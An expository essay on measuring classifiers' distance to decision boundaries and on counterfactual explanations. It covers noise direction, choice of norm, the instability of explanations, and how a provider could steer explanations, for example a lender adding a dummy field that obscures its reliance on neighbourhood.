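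The direction of the noise also affects how often the label changes, even when the boundary is flat. For an input one unit from the boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 2 towards the boundary and 0.2 along it changes the label 31% of the time. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the label changes less than once in a million times. Scher and Trügler accept that linear classifiers avoid the problem of boundary shape, but not the problem of noise direction.

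An image can be very close to a decision boundary even if random noise almost never changes its predicted label. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a flat boundary 0.15 away, which is typical of the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues measured. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels per pixel value has a total length of about 1.7, more than eleven times the boundary distance. But hardly any of it points towards the boundary, so it would change the label only about once in a million times. A real network's boundary bends, so the true figure could be quite different.

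Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on trained classifiers. One was a neural network that used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport would fall below 10 kilometres. The weather data include ten alternative estimates for each time, which let them model the uncertainty of each input separately. They drew random disturbances to estimate the chance that each prediction would change, and used DeepFool to measure the boundary distance.

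Many predictions were almost certain to stay the same, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing. The distances alone could not have shown this because they don't account for uncertainty in the weather data. On two standard datasets of flower measurements and radar signals, the measures ranked some of the test cases differently, so the choice of measure would affect which predictions to double-check. The sampling method works only with a small number of input features, and Scher and Trügler offer no general solution for photographs. It also needs a realistic model of the disturbances, and ten estimates of ten variables cannot fully describe how the errors vary together.

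### Comparing the distances of two images

The ranking of images by boundary distance can depend on the choice of norm. Suppose one two-pixel image has a score of 140 and a gradient of (3, 4), and another has a score of 130 and a gradient of (5, 0). If both boundaries are flat, the second image is nearer to its boundary in L2 distance (26 versus 28), but the first is nearer in L-infinity distance (20 versus 26).

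The distance also depends on the units and the image size. Changing every value by one level has an L2 length of about 1.5 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and about 3.0 in one of 448 by 448, although the two changes would look much the same. Because a search gives only an upper bound on the distance, part of the difference between two measured distances may reflect how well the search worked on each image. A comparison is fairest when the images are the same size and the classifier, norm and search are the same. Even then, it ranks the images only by their worst-case sensitivity under that norm.

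### Similar inputs with different explanations

Artelt and colleagues describe two rejected loan applicants with similar finances. One learns that she needs slightly more income, while the other learns that he needs much more income and several other changes. They consider this difference unfair to individuals. They measure an explanation's instability as the average distance the counterfactual moves when they add random noise to the original input.

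For a linear classifier with weights $w$ of length 1 and noise with covariance $\Sigma$, they prove that the expected squared movement of the closest counterfactual is

$$\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma) - w^\top \Sigma\, w.$$

If the noise is independent with variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, this equals $d - 1$. They call it a curse of dimensionality for explanations.

The result is less alarming than it sounds because the noise also moves the original input. The input moves by an expected squared distance of $d$, and the counterfactual moves slightly less. The advice a user receives is the change from the input to the counterfactual. That change always points along $w$, and its expected squared variation is 1 regardless of the number of dimensions.

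Their experiments suggest the same. They measured the median L1 distance between the counterfactuals of original and perturbed inputs. Plausible counterfactuals, which must lie where the target class is common, moved less than the closest ones. The table below shows the results for softmax regression, a linear classifier. The third column is the average L1 size of the noise, calculated from the number of features.

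| Data | Features | Size of the noise | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did. For wine, the plausible counterfactuals moved much less, probably because the search drew them towards the same typical examples of the target class. A method that gave everyone the same typical example would have zero instability but wouldn't explain any individual case.

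A curved boundary can produce a more serious instability. In the parabola example, the input (0, 9.5) is equally close to the boundary points (3, 9) and (−3, 9), and moving it 0.01 to the right or left makes the point on that side nearer. So two inputs 0.02 apart get counterfactuals about 6 apart, which change $x_1$ in opposite directions. Artelt and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactuals of two inputs can differ by at most twice the distance between the inputs plus twice the original input's distance to the boundary. That limit is about 6.1 here, so the example almost reaches it.

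The distance to the boundary doesn't jump between nearby inputs. If one input is 3.04 from the boundary, another input 0.02 away from it is at most 3.06 from the boundary, since one could get there by going through the first input. Two almost identical photographs of a shirt could therefore be nearly the same distance from the boundary while one explanation changes the collar and the other changes the colour, and both explanations would be true of the model. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, though Freiesleben notes that it is still unclear how many and which ones.

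### Steering the explanation

If several explanations of a decision are true, whoever provides one can choose the convenient one without saying anything false. A law school could reasonably keep race fixed when searching for counterfactuals, because students cannot change it. Its explanations would then mention only grades and exam scores, even though Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals that changed black students' race. An explanation meant to guide action can therefore hide a reason to contest the decision.

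A more determined organisation could alter the model. Suppose a lender's score depends on an applicant's neighbourhood, and the application form has an optional field that everyone leaves at zero. The lender could give that field a weight of 20 without changing any decision, because a zero adds nothing to the score. But the nearest boundary point would then differ from the application mainly in the harmless field, and hardly at all in the neighbourhood. Comparing the model's decisions on past applications before and after the alteration would not reveal the trick, but it would show up if the search for the nearest boundary point held the empty field fixed or considered only realistic applications.

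Outsiders may also be able to exploit explanations. Artelt and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to an input arbitrarily altered a heatmap or a list of important features, and add that counterfactuals are unstable in the same way. If an applicant is close to where the nearest boundary point changes abruptly, a trivial change to the form could lead to quite different advice.

### The case for using the distance

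Most of these objections concern what people infer from the distance, not whether the distance is correct. If a search finds that changing each pixel value in a photograph by at most one level changes its label, the classifier has a weakness that anyone who controls the file can exploit. Knowing this is useful for a filter that sellers want to get past, even if people disagree about what the altered pixels mean.

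A long measured distance doesn't show that a decision is robust, because the search may have missed a closer boundary point. Scher and Trügler describe an insurer that checks how robust each decision is and sends the doubtful ones to a person to reassess. They would measure robustness by the probability that the label changes. Where no one can model the likely disturbances, a short boundary distance in sensibly scaled features could serve as a rough substitute. Scher and Trügler themselves say that counterfactuals are incomplete for this purpose but not useless.

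The distance is most informative when each dimension is meaningful and the scales suit the question. If a bank's model would approve one applicant with £1,000 more income and another with £15,000 more, both applicants can use those figures, provided the rest of their circumstances stay the same. Even an absurd counterfactual can be useful. An applicant whose closest counterfactual has two more pets cannot sensibly act on it, but she has good grounds to contest the decision, and the bank's engineers have found a fault to repair.
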